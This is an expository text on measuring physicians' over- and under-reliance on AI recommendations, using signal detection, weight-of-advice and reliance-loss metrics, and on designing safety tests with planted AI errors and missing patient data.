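If a warning about the program's errors makes physicians suspicious of everything it recommends, they will follow fewer recommended overdoses but also reject more correct doses, without getting any better at telling them apart. Signal detection theory, a method from research on perception, separates physicians' overall tendency to follow advice from their ability to tell right advice from wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to AI advice, counting following right advice as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm.

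The method gives two figures. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well people distinguish right advice from wrong. The criterion, written c, is how ready they are to follow advice of either kind. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas:

**d′ = z(H) − z(F)**

**c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]**

H is the share of correct recommendations that clinicians follow, and F is the share of incorrect recommendations that they follow. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1, and 16 percent becomes about −1.

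| | H | z(H) | F | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 90% | 1.28 | 20% | −0.84 | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Under load | 85% | 1.04 | 40% | −0.25 | 1.29 | −0.39 |

In the model, each recommendation gives the physician an impression of how sound it is. Right recommendations seem sounder on average, but the impressions vary, so the bell curves for right and wrong advice overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the two peaks. The physician follows any recommendation that seems sounder than some threshold, and the criterion is how far this threshold lies from the midpoint between the peaks.

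A sensitivity of 0 would mean that physicians followed wrong advice as often as correct advice. At 2.12, physicians with no bias toward following or rejecting advice would follow 86 percent of correct recommendations and 14 percent of wrong ones. At 1.29, they would follow 74 percent of correct recommendations and 26 percent of wrong ones. Load therefore made it considerably harder for them to tell an overdose from a safe dose.

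A negative criterion means that physicians tend to follow the AI's advice, and this tendency became stronger under load. Their overall rate of following recommendations was 76 percent in both conditions, but that rate mostly reflects responses to right advice, because four out of five recommendations in the study were right. The criterion gives equal weight to the rates of following right and wrong advice, and the average of these two rates rose from 55 to 62.5 percent under load.

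The two figures can also help explain the extra overdoses that physicians followed. If sensitivity had fallen to 1.29 and the criterion had stayed at −0.22, physicians would have followed about 10 of the 30 overdoses and rejected about 23 of the 120 right doses. Their stronger leaning toward following accounts for the other two overdoses, but it also led them to reject about five fewer right doses. Most of the harm in this example comes from lost sensitivity, so the maker would probably do better to make the evidence easier to see, for example by putting the earlier weight beside the current one, than to tell physicians to be more skeptical.

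Testers who look only at accuracy can miss a shift in the criterion. Benk and Miller gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone and others were helped by a simulated AI that was right 70 percent of the time. Overall accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Their criterion was about 0.2 lower than that of people working alone, and 0.34 lower when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but no different criterion. All participants were members of the public, so this result only weakly supports the paper's claim that experts are equally susceptible. The criterion values are not comparable with those for the dosing program, because here the criterion was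 for responding "theme present" rather than "follow".

Signal detection does not work well with very few cases per person. Each physician in the invented study sees only one overdose in each condition, so F is either 0 or 100 percent, and z is infinite for both. Researchers get around this by adjusting extreme rates. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) replaces 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials. With one overdose, both become 50 percent, so a physician who followed it looks the same as one who rejected it. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) instead adds 0.5 to every count and 1 to every total. This gives different rates, 25 and 75 percent, but they depend more on the adjustment than on what the physician did.

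The testers therefore have to pool the physicians, as the table does, and pooling can mislead when physicians differ in how readily they follow recommendations. One physician might follow 98 percent of right recommendations and 50 percent of wrong ones, while another follows 50 percent of right ones and 2 percent of wrong ones. Each has a sensitivity of about 2, but their pooled rates of 74 and 26 percent give about 1.3. Part of the fall from 2.12 to 1.29 could therefore have occurred because load made some physicians more trusting and others more suspicious.

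### Asking for an answer first

None of the figures so far show whether the program misled a physician or the physician would have made the same mistake without it. To find out, testers can ask the physician for a dose before showing the recommendation, then let the physician revise that dose. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this order.

Suppose the testers do this in the quiet condition and, to keep the arithmetic simple, the final counts stay the same.

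| Recommendation | Physician's first dose | Cases | Final dose right | Final dose wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | 26 | 24 | 2 |
| Wrong | The same overdose | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Physicians still order six overdoses. In two of these cases, the physician had started with a safe dose, while in the other four, the physician had used the wrong weight themselves. All six orders belong in the over-reliance rate because they all put patients in danger, but changing how the program presents its advice might prevent only the first two. Preventing the other four would require a clearer sign that the recorded weight is wrong.

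The simplest measure from such data is the switch fraction, the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. Here it is 20 of 150, or 13 percent. It is of little use on its own because it counts the 18 switches that were improvements the same way as the two that were overdoses.

Schemmer and colleagues divide the switches according to whether the advice was right:

**relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases with a wrong first answer and right advice**

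**relative self-reliance = right first answers kept ÷ cases with a right first answer and wrong advice**

For the dosing program, relative AI reliance is 18 of 30, or 60 percent, and relative self-reliance is 24 of 26, or 92 percent. The ideal for both is 100 percent. Physicians seldom give up a safe dose because of the program's advice, but they also miss many chances to correct an unsafe dose by following it.

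Either figure is easy to misread alone, since people who never change their minds have perfect self-reliance. In the hotel review experiment, participants who saw no highlighted words kept 72 percent of their right answers when the AI was wrong, which means they switched to wrong advice 28 percent of the time. They switched to right advice 30 percent of the time, so they hardly distinguished between the two and were mostly just reluctant to switch. Schemmer and colleagues nevertheless took the 72 percent as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice to a high degree. Participants who saw highlighted words distinguished modestly better, switching to wrong advice 31 percent of the time and to right advice 39 percent of the time.

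Both measures also exclude every case in which the first answer matched the advice, including the four overdoses that physicians chose on their own. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes an alternative called "technology dominance," which uses odds ratios instead of proportions to show whether the AI moved final decisions in a good or bad direction.

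The measured rate of overreliance depends on which readings are in the denominator. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI. They report an automation bias rate of 7 percent, because in 38 of 560 assisted readings a previously right judgment became wrong after wrong advice. But this error was possible only when the first judgment was right and the AI was wrong, and the 560 include other readings. If, for example, only 190 readings had met both conditions, the rate among them would have been 20 percent.

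Even the sign of the criterion can depend on which cases are counted. Berger and colleagues calculate hits and false alarms only for cases in which the person's first answer and the advice disagree. For the table above, this method gives a sensitivity of about 1.7 and a criterion of about +0.6, which means that physicians lean toward their own dose. Across all cases, the criterion is −0.22, which means that the same physicians lean toward following the advice. The sign changes because physicians usually follow advice that they already agree with and often resist advice that they disagree with.

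Asking for a first answer changes the behavior the testers want to measure. A physician who has to name a dose must look at the weight and may notice that it is wrong, while one who sees a recommendation immediately may never look. Asking for an answer first is a mild form of "cognitive forcing", which means making people think before they take advice. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the methods that have improved reliance. People may also be unwilling to abandon an answer they have already given. Across ten datasets from medicine and other fields, Berger and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer only 34 percent of the time when it was right, and kept their own 80 percent of the time when the AI was wrong.

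These figures do not prove that answering before seeing the AI's advice made people less willing to change their answers, and the size of any effect is unclear. In one experiment on predicting whether defendants would be rearrested, some people made their own prediction before seeing an AI's, while others saw the AI's prediction at once. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalyzed the data and questioned that conclusion because the best achievable results differed between the groups.

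The effect is a concern for a summative test because it would probably make over-reliance look rarer than it is. The testers should show the recommendation when the released program would show it. To learn how often physicians make the same mistake alone, they can give the cases to a separate group without the program. This gives an estimate of how many physicians the program misled, but not which ones. Testers could also use a two-week break, as Rosbach and colleagues did, but people may give different answers on different days, and some apparent switches would then have nothing to do with the advice.

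### Weight of advice

A dose is a number, so a physician can follow a recommendation in part. Suppose the right dose is 1,000 milligrams and the program recommends 2,200. A physician who first chose 1,000 might compromise on 1,600 after seeing the recommendation. This counts as a rejection in the two error rates, even though the program led the physician to order 60 percent too much.

The weight of advice measures how far someone moves toward a recommendation:

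**weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)**

In this example, the measure is 600 ÷ 1,200, or 0.5. A value of 0 means the physician ignored the advice, and 1 means the physician adopted it completely. In the pathology experiment, a variant of this measure averaged 0.51, so on average participants moved about halfway from their own estimate to the AI's.

Rosbach and colleagues point out several problems with the formula. If the first answer equals the advice, it divides by zero. If the physician moves away from the advice or beyond it, the result falls below 0 or above 1, and researchers often cut such values off, which can distort the average. The variant that they used themselves avoids this:

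**normalized weight = |final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)**

The score always lies between 0 and 1, but it does not show the direction of the change. A physician who moved from 1,000 to 1,800 milligrams would score 0.67, and so would one who moved from 1,000 past the recommendation to 3,400.

Neither version accounts for whether the advice was right, so testers must calculate the average separately for right and wrong recommendations. They also need a first answer, which brings its own difficulties. In a summative test, it may be more practical to set a range of safe doses for each patient in advance and record whether the final order falls within it. An order for 1,600 milligrams would then be recorded as dangerous, whether or not it counted as following the advice.

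### Comparing physicians with an ideal decision-maker

Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from one's own. They object to calling reliance appropriate whenever someone follows right advice and rejects wrong advice, because nobody can know in advance which advice is right. In the table of first answers, the physicians' dose differed from the program's in 56 cases, and the physicians took the program's dose in 20 of them (36 percent). An ideal decision-maker would have taken it in the 30 cases where it was right (54 percent). By this definition, the physicians under-relied on the program overall, even though two of them switched to an overdose.

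The method then divides the physicians' losses into two parts. Reliance loss comes from taking the AI's answer too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from taking it in the wrong cases. To calculate them, one compares four results:

- the **baseline**, which is the better of always using the AI's answer and always using one's own
- the **benchmark**, which is the best possible choice between the two answers in every case
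- the **limited benchmark**, which is the best possible result for someone who takes the AI's answer as often as the physicians did
- the **actual result**

When the results are costs, the formulas are:

**reliance loss = (limited benchmark − benchmark) ÷ (baseline − benchmark)**

**discrimination loss = (actual result − limited benchmark) ÷ (baseline − benchmark)**

The maker also has to decide how heavily to penalize each error. The table shows the quiet condition twice, first with a penalty of 1 point for every wrong dose and then with the penalty for an overdose raised to 5.

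| | Every wrong dose costs 1 | An overdose costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30 (program alone) | 50 (physicians alone) |
| Benchmark | 4 | 20 |
| Limited benchmark | 14 | 30 |
| Actual result | 18 | 42 |
| Reliance loss | 38% | 33% |
| Discrimination loss | 15% | 40% |

If all errors are equally harmful, the main problem is that physicians use the program too little, and the maker might try to raise their confidence in it. But raising their confidence could be dangerous if overdoses are worse than other errors, because the main problem is then that physicians cannot always tell when the program is wrong. The method's great advantage over the two error rates is that it accounts for how harmful each error is.

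Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. The original researchers had suspected that explanations failed to improve results because they led people to over-rely on the AI. People did accept its answers too often, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from misjudging which answers to accept.

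The method requires a first answer, and the benchmark is hard to estimate. The value of 4 in the table assumes that an ideal decision-maker could recognize the better dose in every case, which may be impossible with the information on the screen. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this overstates what people could achieve and suggest grouping similar cases to get a more cautious estimate, but with only ten cases per physician, the groups would be very small. The costs are also a matter of judgment, and a maker who chose them after seeing the results could make either problem look like the main one.

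### Whether reliance is the right thing to measure

*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that studies of clinical AI focus too much on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance, and so miss when the AI is useful to clinicians.

Clinicians can follow part of a recommendation and reject the rest. A physician might use the program's interval between doses but lower the dose. The AI may also have a different role in a study than in a hospital, where the recommendation might appear only after the physician has placed an order. The AI's task is usually only one part of the clinician's work, so a wrong recommendation may prompt a further test that corrects the error. Clinicians may also find uses for the AI that nobody planned. A physician who sees the kidney value on the dosing screen might remember to stop another drug that damages the kidneys, and no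 measure of reliance would include this benefit.

The objection is persuasive when applied to research into whether clinical AI does any good. If physicians rejected every recommendation but used the screen to spot failing kidneys, the program might be worth having despite an under-reliance rate of 100 percent. A summative test has the narrower purpose of establishing whether people can use the program without serious harm. Helping physicians spot one patient's failing kidneys does not protect the next patient from receiving 2.2 times the right dose. Sivaraman and colleagues themselves consider it "undoubtedly essential" to calibrate reliance when error-prone systems perform critical tasks, and they do not want researchers to abandon these measures entirely.

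Most of their criticism still matters for a safety test, because an unrealistic case gives an unrealistic error rate. The maker should present the recommendation at the point in the work where physicians will see it in practice, and let them change the dose, telephone the pharmacist or order another blood test. The testers also need to decide beforehand how to score what happens. For example, a physician might order the overdose but also ask a nurse to weigh the patient. The patient is safe if the new weight arrives before the infusion starts and the physician corrects the order, but if it arrives an hour later, the patient has already received the drug.

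## Test cases with planted AI errors and missing patient data

A good program errs too rarely for ordinary cases to reveal over-reliance. If the dosing program errs in 3 percent of cases and 15 physicians treat ten simulated patients each, only about four of the physicians will see an error. Some of those errors would be too small to harm anyone, and others, like the swapped blood sample, would be impossible for a physician to catch. So the testers have to plant wrong recommendations in some of the cases.

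Planting errors makes them more frequent in the test than in clinical use. In the hypothetical study with 30 physicians, 20 percent of the recommendations are wrong, almost seven times the program's actual error rate. A physician who has just caught an overdose has good reason to check the next dose closely, so over-reliance may appear less common in the test than it will be in the hospital.

### Complacency and first failures

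Long runs of correct advice have the opposite effect. Psychologists call it complacency when people check an automated system too little because they count on it to work. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft in four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions and missed some. The share it caught stayed constant for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant condition were substantially worse than the others at noticing what the routine had missed. When monitoring was the only task, people did very well in both conditions.

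A program that rarely errs is closer to the set-up in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), where the automation failed only once. More of the people doing three flight tasks at once noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than when it came in the last ten. People who only monitored the engines did equally well in both periods. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) likewise found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A physician who treats one simulated patient at a time, with no other tasks, will therefore probably check the program more than a busy colleague would.

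In the two flight experiments, people had to notice something the automation had missed, which is closer to an omission error than to ordering a recommended overdose. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, studied wrong advice directly. They trained 88 engineering students to run a spacecraft's simulated life support system. When a fault occurred, an automated aid diagnosed it and offered to repair it. The students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, but they also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to an icon that appeared at random.

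The aid gave each student either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. Half of the students also received a wrong diagnosis at the start. The table shows how many students followed the final, wrong diagnosis.

| | After 5 right diagnoses | After 20 right diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier wrong diagnosis | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One wrong diagnosis at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

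A single earlier error cut over-reliance to less than a quarter. In the longer sessions, students who had seen an early error also looked at more of the readings needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses (97 percent, against 92 percent for the others), and their trust in the aid stayed lower than the other group's. The number of correct diagnoses before the final error made no significant difference, but with 22 students in each group, the study could have detected only a large one.

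In the invented study, each physician sees the AI recommend one overdose in the quiet room and one under load. If everyone did the quiet cases first, the 24 of 30 physicians who rejected the overdose there would already be on guard when the interruptions began, and the share who followed the second overdose, 40 percent, would understate the effect of load. Half of the physicians should therefore start under load, and the testers should report responses to the first error each physician saw separately.

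In the spacecraft experiment, a student who followed the early wrong diagnosis could discover the mistake, because the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair. A physician who orders an overdose for an invented patient may never find out. Only physicians who catch the first error become suspicious of the AI. Announcing the right dose after every case would alert everyone to the errors, so between cases testers should give only feedback that physicians would get at work.

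### How many errors to plant

The maker has to trade realism against time and numbers. The table compares three designs for 30 physicians, assuming each case takes six minutes.

| Design | Cases per physician | Planted errors per physician | Share wrong | Time per physician | Decisions on wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented study | 10 | 2 | 20% | 1 hour | 60, half of them first errors |
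| One late error | 10 | 1 | 10% | 1 hour | 30, all first errors |
| Real error rate | 33 | 1 | 3% | 3.3 hours | 30, all first errors |

Matching the real error rate would take more than three hours per physician, and by then tiredness would also affect the results. A single late error is better for estimating over-reliance, because the physician has already seen nine correct recommendations over nearly an hour, and no earlier planted error has put them on guard. But no physician sees an error in both the quiet and high-load conditions, so the manufacturer can only compare the conditions between two groups of 15, which is too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

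The FDA allows participants to use a device several times in a session if people use it often and need practice to become proficient, and it asks the maker to justify the number of uses. The maker of the dosing program could justify the run of ordinary cases on these grounds, since most physicians who encounter a wrong dose in the hospital will have used the program many times before.

It is still worth planting more errors after the first if there is time. They give a poor estimate of over-reliance at work, but they can expose design faults. If a physician who has just caught an overdose, and is therefore looking for errors, still overlooks the next wrong weight, the display is probably bad.

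### A trial with errors in half the cases

Researchers in Pakistan planted errors much more often in a randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which ran from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and the usual reference works. Twenty-two physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, while the other 22 received the recommendations without these errors.

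| | No planted errors | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (95% interval −19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (95% interval −26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include both cases with correct advice and cases with errors. If the correct advice helped both groups equally, the errors lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points in the cases that contained them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

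The trial is strong evidence that plausible wrong advice misleads trained physicians, but it gives no over-reliance rate. According to its registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed each one, for their top diagnosis and for sensible next steps. A physician could name the right illness and still lose points for weak evidence. This is a reasonable way to study reasoning, but in a safety test, partial credit for a good explanation could mask a dangerous decision.

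The trial also can't show whether the training helped because, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, every participant had taken it. It is also unclear how the high share of errors affected the result. If physicians grew suspicious after the first bad recommendation, rarer errors would have misled them more often. Comparing each physician's first flawed case with the later ones would help settle this.

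### Choosing the errors

Both groups in the trial worked on the same six cases, so a difficult case could not pass for an effect of wrong advice. Testers of the dosing program can do the same by preparing each case in two versions. The patient, the history and the other tasks stay the same, but the recorded weight is 70 kilograms in one version and 154 in the other, and half of the physicians see each. A set of cases might look like this:

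| Case | What is wrong with the output | Possible harm | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight entered in pounds | Dose 2.2 times too high | Kidney damage | Earlier weight on the same screen |
| Weight typed as 40 instead of 70 kilograms | Dose 43 percent too low | Infection spreads | Earlier weight on the same screen |
| Kidney result three weeks old | Interval between doses too short | Drug builds up, kidney damage | Date of the result, one click away |
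| Second drug that harms the kidneys | Usual warning does not appear | Kidney damage | Medication list |
| Patient who does weigh 154 kilograms | Nothing | Infection spreads if the physician halves the dose | Date and source of the weight |

The test cases cover different types of output because people may catch a wrong dose and still overlook a wrong interval or a missing warning. Missing warnings need a separate case. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71 percent without the AI to 39 percent with it. The study was small and included unusually many AI errors, but a maker who tested only wrong recommendations would miss this kind of problem.

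A planted error also has to be plausible. If the program recommended a hundred times the usual dose, nearly everyone would reject it, and the test would not show whether they check ordinary doses. The registry record of the Pakistani trial, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, specifies errors that are subtle but clinically significant and that trained doctors should be able to identify. The best source is the errors the program made in accuracy testing, which are plausible by definition. The maker can choose among them in rough proportion to how often they occur and how much harm they could do.

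To find out whether physicians can detect an error, the testers can show the case to a few who will not take part in the test, tell them that something is wrong, and give them plenty of time. If most still can't find the error, the evidence is too well hidden, and following the advice would not be a use error. If they find it immediately, the case may be too easy, although the maker should keep it if the program often makes that kind of error.

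Each error should be large enough to endanger the patient, and the set should include both underdoses and overdoses. Physicians who have learned to fear overdoses might catch all of them but miss the underdoses.

### Producing the wrong output

The most realistic way to plant an error is to introduce its cause and let the real program produce the error. For example, testers enter an incorrect weight of 154 in an invented patient record, and the program calculates the overdose and displays it as it would in the hospital. Any explanation or confidence indicator on the screen then matches the wrong dose.

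This works for errors that come from bad data, but testers can't make a program's own model err on demand. To test model errors, they can look for past cases that the program got wrong, remove whatever identifies the patient and replay the recorded output on the final interface. A language model may also give different advice each time it runs, so two physicians with the same patient could face different tests. Replaying recorded output shows them the same recommendation, which experts can review beforehand.

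Fixed outputs are a problem when a physician does something the testers did not plan for. A physician who corrects a wrong weight to 70 kilograms, for example, expects a new dose. If the old dose stays on the screen, the physician may conclude that the program is broken or the case is staged, and then treat the remaining cases differently. The testers therefore need either a recorded output for every correction that physicians are likely to make or a live program that calculates new ones.

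### Practice, instructions and debriefing

Practice before the test can change which errors physicians catch. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process with an automated alarm and diagnosis system. Some experienced missed alarms during training, while the others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced missed alarms later made fewer omission errors but just as many commission errors. The experiment was small, but it suggests that experiencing one kind of failure does not protect people against another. Physicians who practice on a case with a wrong weight may therefore catch wrong weights in the test more often than wrong kidney values. Practice cases should contain a planted error only if the hospital's own training will contain one.

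The maker can tell physicians whatever the released product's instructions will tell them, including the error rate. The spacecraft experiment suggests that testers need not worry much that knowing the program can be wrong will make physicians too careful. Reichenbach and colleagues told every student that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to cross-check each diagnosis before confirming it. One in five of those who had not yet seen the aid fail still followed the wrong diagnosis.

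Testers should not tell participants that they have planted errors, or where. Reichenbach and colleagues also told everyone that the session would have five half-hour blocks, although it ended after one or four, so that nobody could guess when the last fault would come. Participants can easily find out about planted errors, however. The Pakistani trial's registration first appeared seven weeks before the trial began, and its public abstract mentions the deliberate errors, so a physician who had looked it up would have known what to expect.

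Putting the main planted error at the end also allows the interview to follow at once. In the spacecraft experiment, the simulation stopped as soon as the student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis. The researchers then asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the student had checked and how those readings fitted together. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not looked at everything they needed. The other five had opened every relevant reading, but four of them seemed not to have taken in what they saw. Judged by their clicks alone, all five would have appeared careful. Similarly, a physician may open the "details" panel without reading the earlier weight.

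The interviewer should begin with neutral questions, such as how the physician arrived at the dose, and reveal the error only afterwards. Once physicians know the weight was wrong, they may sincerely believe they had doubted it. The testers should then explain every planted error, give the right dose and say how often the real program errs. Otherwise a physician might go back to work remembering a wrong dose as the right one, or believing that the program fails in one case out of ten. The testers should also ask participants not to discuss the cases with colleagues who have yet to take the test.

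### Who decides what the right answer is

Before the test, somebody independent of the dosing program has to decide the right dose for each patient. If the maker used the program's own formula, the formula's mistakes would count as right answers. The maker might instead ask an emergency physician, an infection specialist, a kidney specialist and a pharmacist. Each would work alone from the information participants will have, without seeing the program's recommendation, and write down a range of safe doses and intervals. They would then meet to discuss their differences. If they still disagreed about a patient, the testers should drop that case, because they could not fairly call either answer an error.

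The panel also has to judge unanticipated responses. In the Pakistani trial, three physicians who did not know which advice a participant had received scored the answers against expert-validated criteria. Blinding makes sense here too, because an assessor who knows that a case contained an overdose may read an ambiguous order as a sign of over-reliance.

### When patient data are missing

Emergency physicians often have to prescribe before all the results are in. If the record that the dosing program reads has no kidney result, what the physician should do depends on whether only the program lacks the result or the physician lacks it too.

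In one type of test case, the physician has information that the program lacks. For example, the patient has come from another hospital with a letter reporting that the kidneys are failing. The physician has read the letter, but the program uses only the electronic record, so the physician should correct the program's recommendation.

**Data missing only for the physician.** The laboratory has just sent a result showing failing kidneys. The program has used it, but the physician last opened the record ten minutes ago, before the result arrived. The recommended interval is right but looks far too long to the physician. The danger is under-reliance, and the right response is to look up the result behind the recommendation and then follow the recommendation.

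In this test case, both the physician and the program lack the data to predict how quickly the patient will clear the drug, because nobody has taken a blood sample yet. The physician therefore can't determine whether the recommendation is right by thinking about it more.

When the program lacks the result, its designers can have it do one of three things. The table gives the right response to each.

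| What the program does | Only the program lacks the result | Nobody has the result |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses silently: assumes healthy kidneys and displays "kidney function: normal" | Reject the recommendation and enter the value from the letter | Notice that the value has no date, and obtain the test before relying on the interval |
| Warns: gives the same recommendation with the note "no kidney result, healthy kidneys assumed" | Enter the value from the letter and use the new recommendation | Obtain the test before relying on the interval |
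| Declines: displays "no recommendation without a kidney result" | Enter the value from the letter, or work out the dose by hand | Obtain the test, then ask the program again |

"Obtain the test first" needs a limit, because a patient with a severe infection may be unable to wait. Kidney function determines how quickly the drug leaves the body, so it matters less for the first dose than for later doses. If the patient's blood pressure is falling, the right response is to give a first dose that the panel considers safe even for weak kidneys, order the test at the same time, and set the dosing interval when the result arrives. If the patient is stable and the laboratory needs half an hour, it may be better to wait. The panel should specify the acceptable delay for each patient.

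The simulation must let physicians order the test, with an order button that works and a result that arrives after a realistic delay. If physicians can only follow, change or dismiss the recommendation, the testers won't learn which physicians would have ordered the test.

Ordering a test neither follows nor rejects the AI's recommendation, so the testers have to count it separately. Otherwise a physician who ordered more tests in every case would have an over-reliance rate of zero. At least one case should make ordering more tests the wrong choice. For example, the patient could have complete data, a correct AI recommendation and dangerously low blood pressure, so that any further test would be a harmful delay.

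Users can also create gaps themselves. Suppose a colleague calls the physician away before she fills in the field for whether the patient is on dialysis, and when she returns, she moves on without completing it. If the program treats the blank as a "no", it calculates the interval from an answer nobody gave, and nothing on the screen looks incomplete. The right response is to go back and fill in the field, but a physician who has forgotten it has little reason to do so.

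One suitable remedy, listed among the protective measures in the FDA's 2016 guidance, is a warning screen that tells users what they must do before they proceed, such as entering specific data. The FDA ranks such measures above written warnings and training but below designs that remove the hazard. The dosing program could require someone to answer the question before it calculates a dose, or it could take the answer from the record. A test case in which the field is blank when the physician returns would show whether the chosen remedy works.

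### Warning and declining

The maker has to decide during formative tests whether the program will guess, warn or decline when patient data are missing, because the final test covers only the released program's behavior. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) offers some evidence against guessing without a warning. Participants ran a simulated process with an aid that worked perfectly for several trials, then unexpectedly gave wrong advice to one group and no advice to another. Missing advice made people slower and somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced their accuracy much more. Wickens and colleagues conclude that an aid should indicate when its confidence is low.

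A second trial of physicians with AI training also supports using warnings. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which again contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a colored traffic light. The researchers derived these ratings from three language models. This group's reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher (95 percent interval 1.4 to 13.9) than those of the physicians who did not see this information.

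Since the group received both aids together, the trial can't show which one helped. The planted errors may also have made the traffic light look better than it is, because other models can probably spot an error inserted by a researcher more easily than one that language models tend to share. For a program with warnings, it is therefore particularly important to test errors that it actually made, shown with whatever warning it gave.

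When an AI declines to answer, this may affect later cases, too. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied AI abstention, where a system withholds advice in some cases. They asked members of the public to make eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each scenario had two good options and others that were clearly worse. Participants chose, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they had been right.

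One group's AI gave advice on every decision. The other group had read that the AI would give advice when its input was likely to be useful. On two of this group's first six decisions, picked at random, the AI displayed only "No advice available." Both groups received advice under the same conditions for the last two decisions. The analysis included 455 of the 600 recruits. The table shows how often they switched to the AI's recommendation in those last two decisions.

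| | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their own financial skill highly (top 30 percent) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Confident and less confident people differed in their response to abstention, and the difference was statistically significant. The small fall among the less confident was not significant on its own. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the rise among the confident to a lighter mental burden, since these people had fewer recommendations to reconcile with their own opinions.

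Another possible explanation is that confident people tired of useless advice. Where the abstaining AI stayed silent, the other AI told people to take the alternative good option, whatever they had chosen, so anyone who had already chosen well was told to switch for no benefit. If so, the experiment shows the harm of useless advice as much as the benefit of abstention.

For a safety test, the greater limitation is that the AI's advice was never wrong, so the experiment could not show any harm from following it more often. Physicians who see the dosing program withhold a recommendation because a kidney result is missing might conclude that it gives recommendations only when they are reliable, and might then check the next weight less carefully. That would reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance. The experiment also included no clinicians, so the maker has to test for this effect itself.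 It can place the case with the wrong weight soon after a case in which the program withholds a recommendation for half of the physicians, and before that case for the other half.

### What simulated cases leave out

Simulations remove some clues to an error. A text-only test may exaggerate over-reliance on a wrong weight, because a physician at the bedside can usually see that a patient does not weigh 154 kilograms. Using an actor or a photograph restores that clue. However, physicians at some hospitals place orders from a workstation down the hall, and a text-only test may be more realistic for them.

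No session can reproduce months of daily use. Nine correct recommendations in a row can make physicians less watchful, but a physician who has followed a thousand without incident may behave differently from anyone in the test. *Augmentation or erosion?* makes a related point about the mammography experiment with 27 radiologists. The suggested rating was correct in the first ten cases, to establish the system's credibility, and wrong in 12 of the next 40, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use. The readings also had no consequences for patients. The review concludes that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but that the experiment does not show how large the effect is in routine screening.

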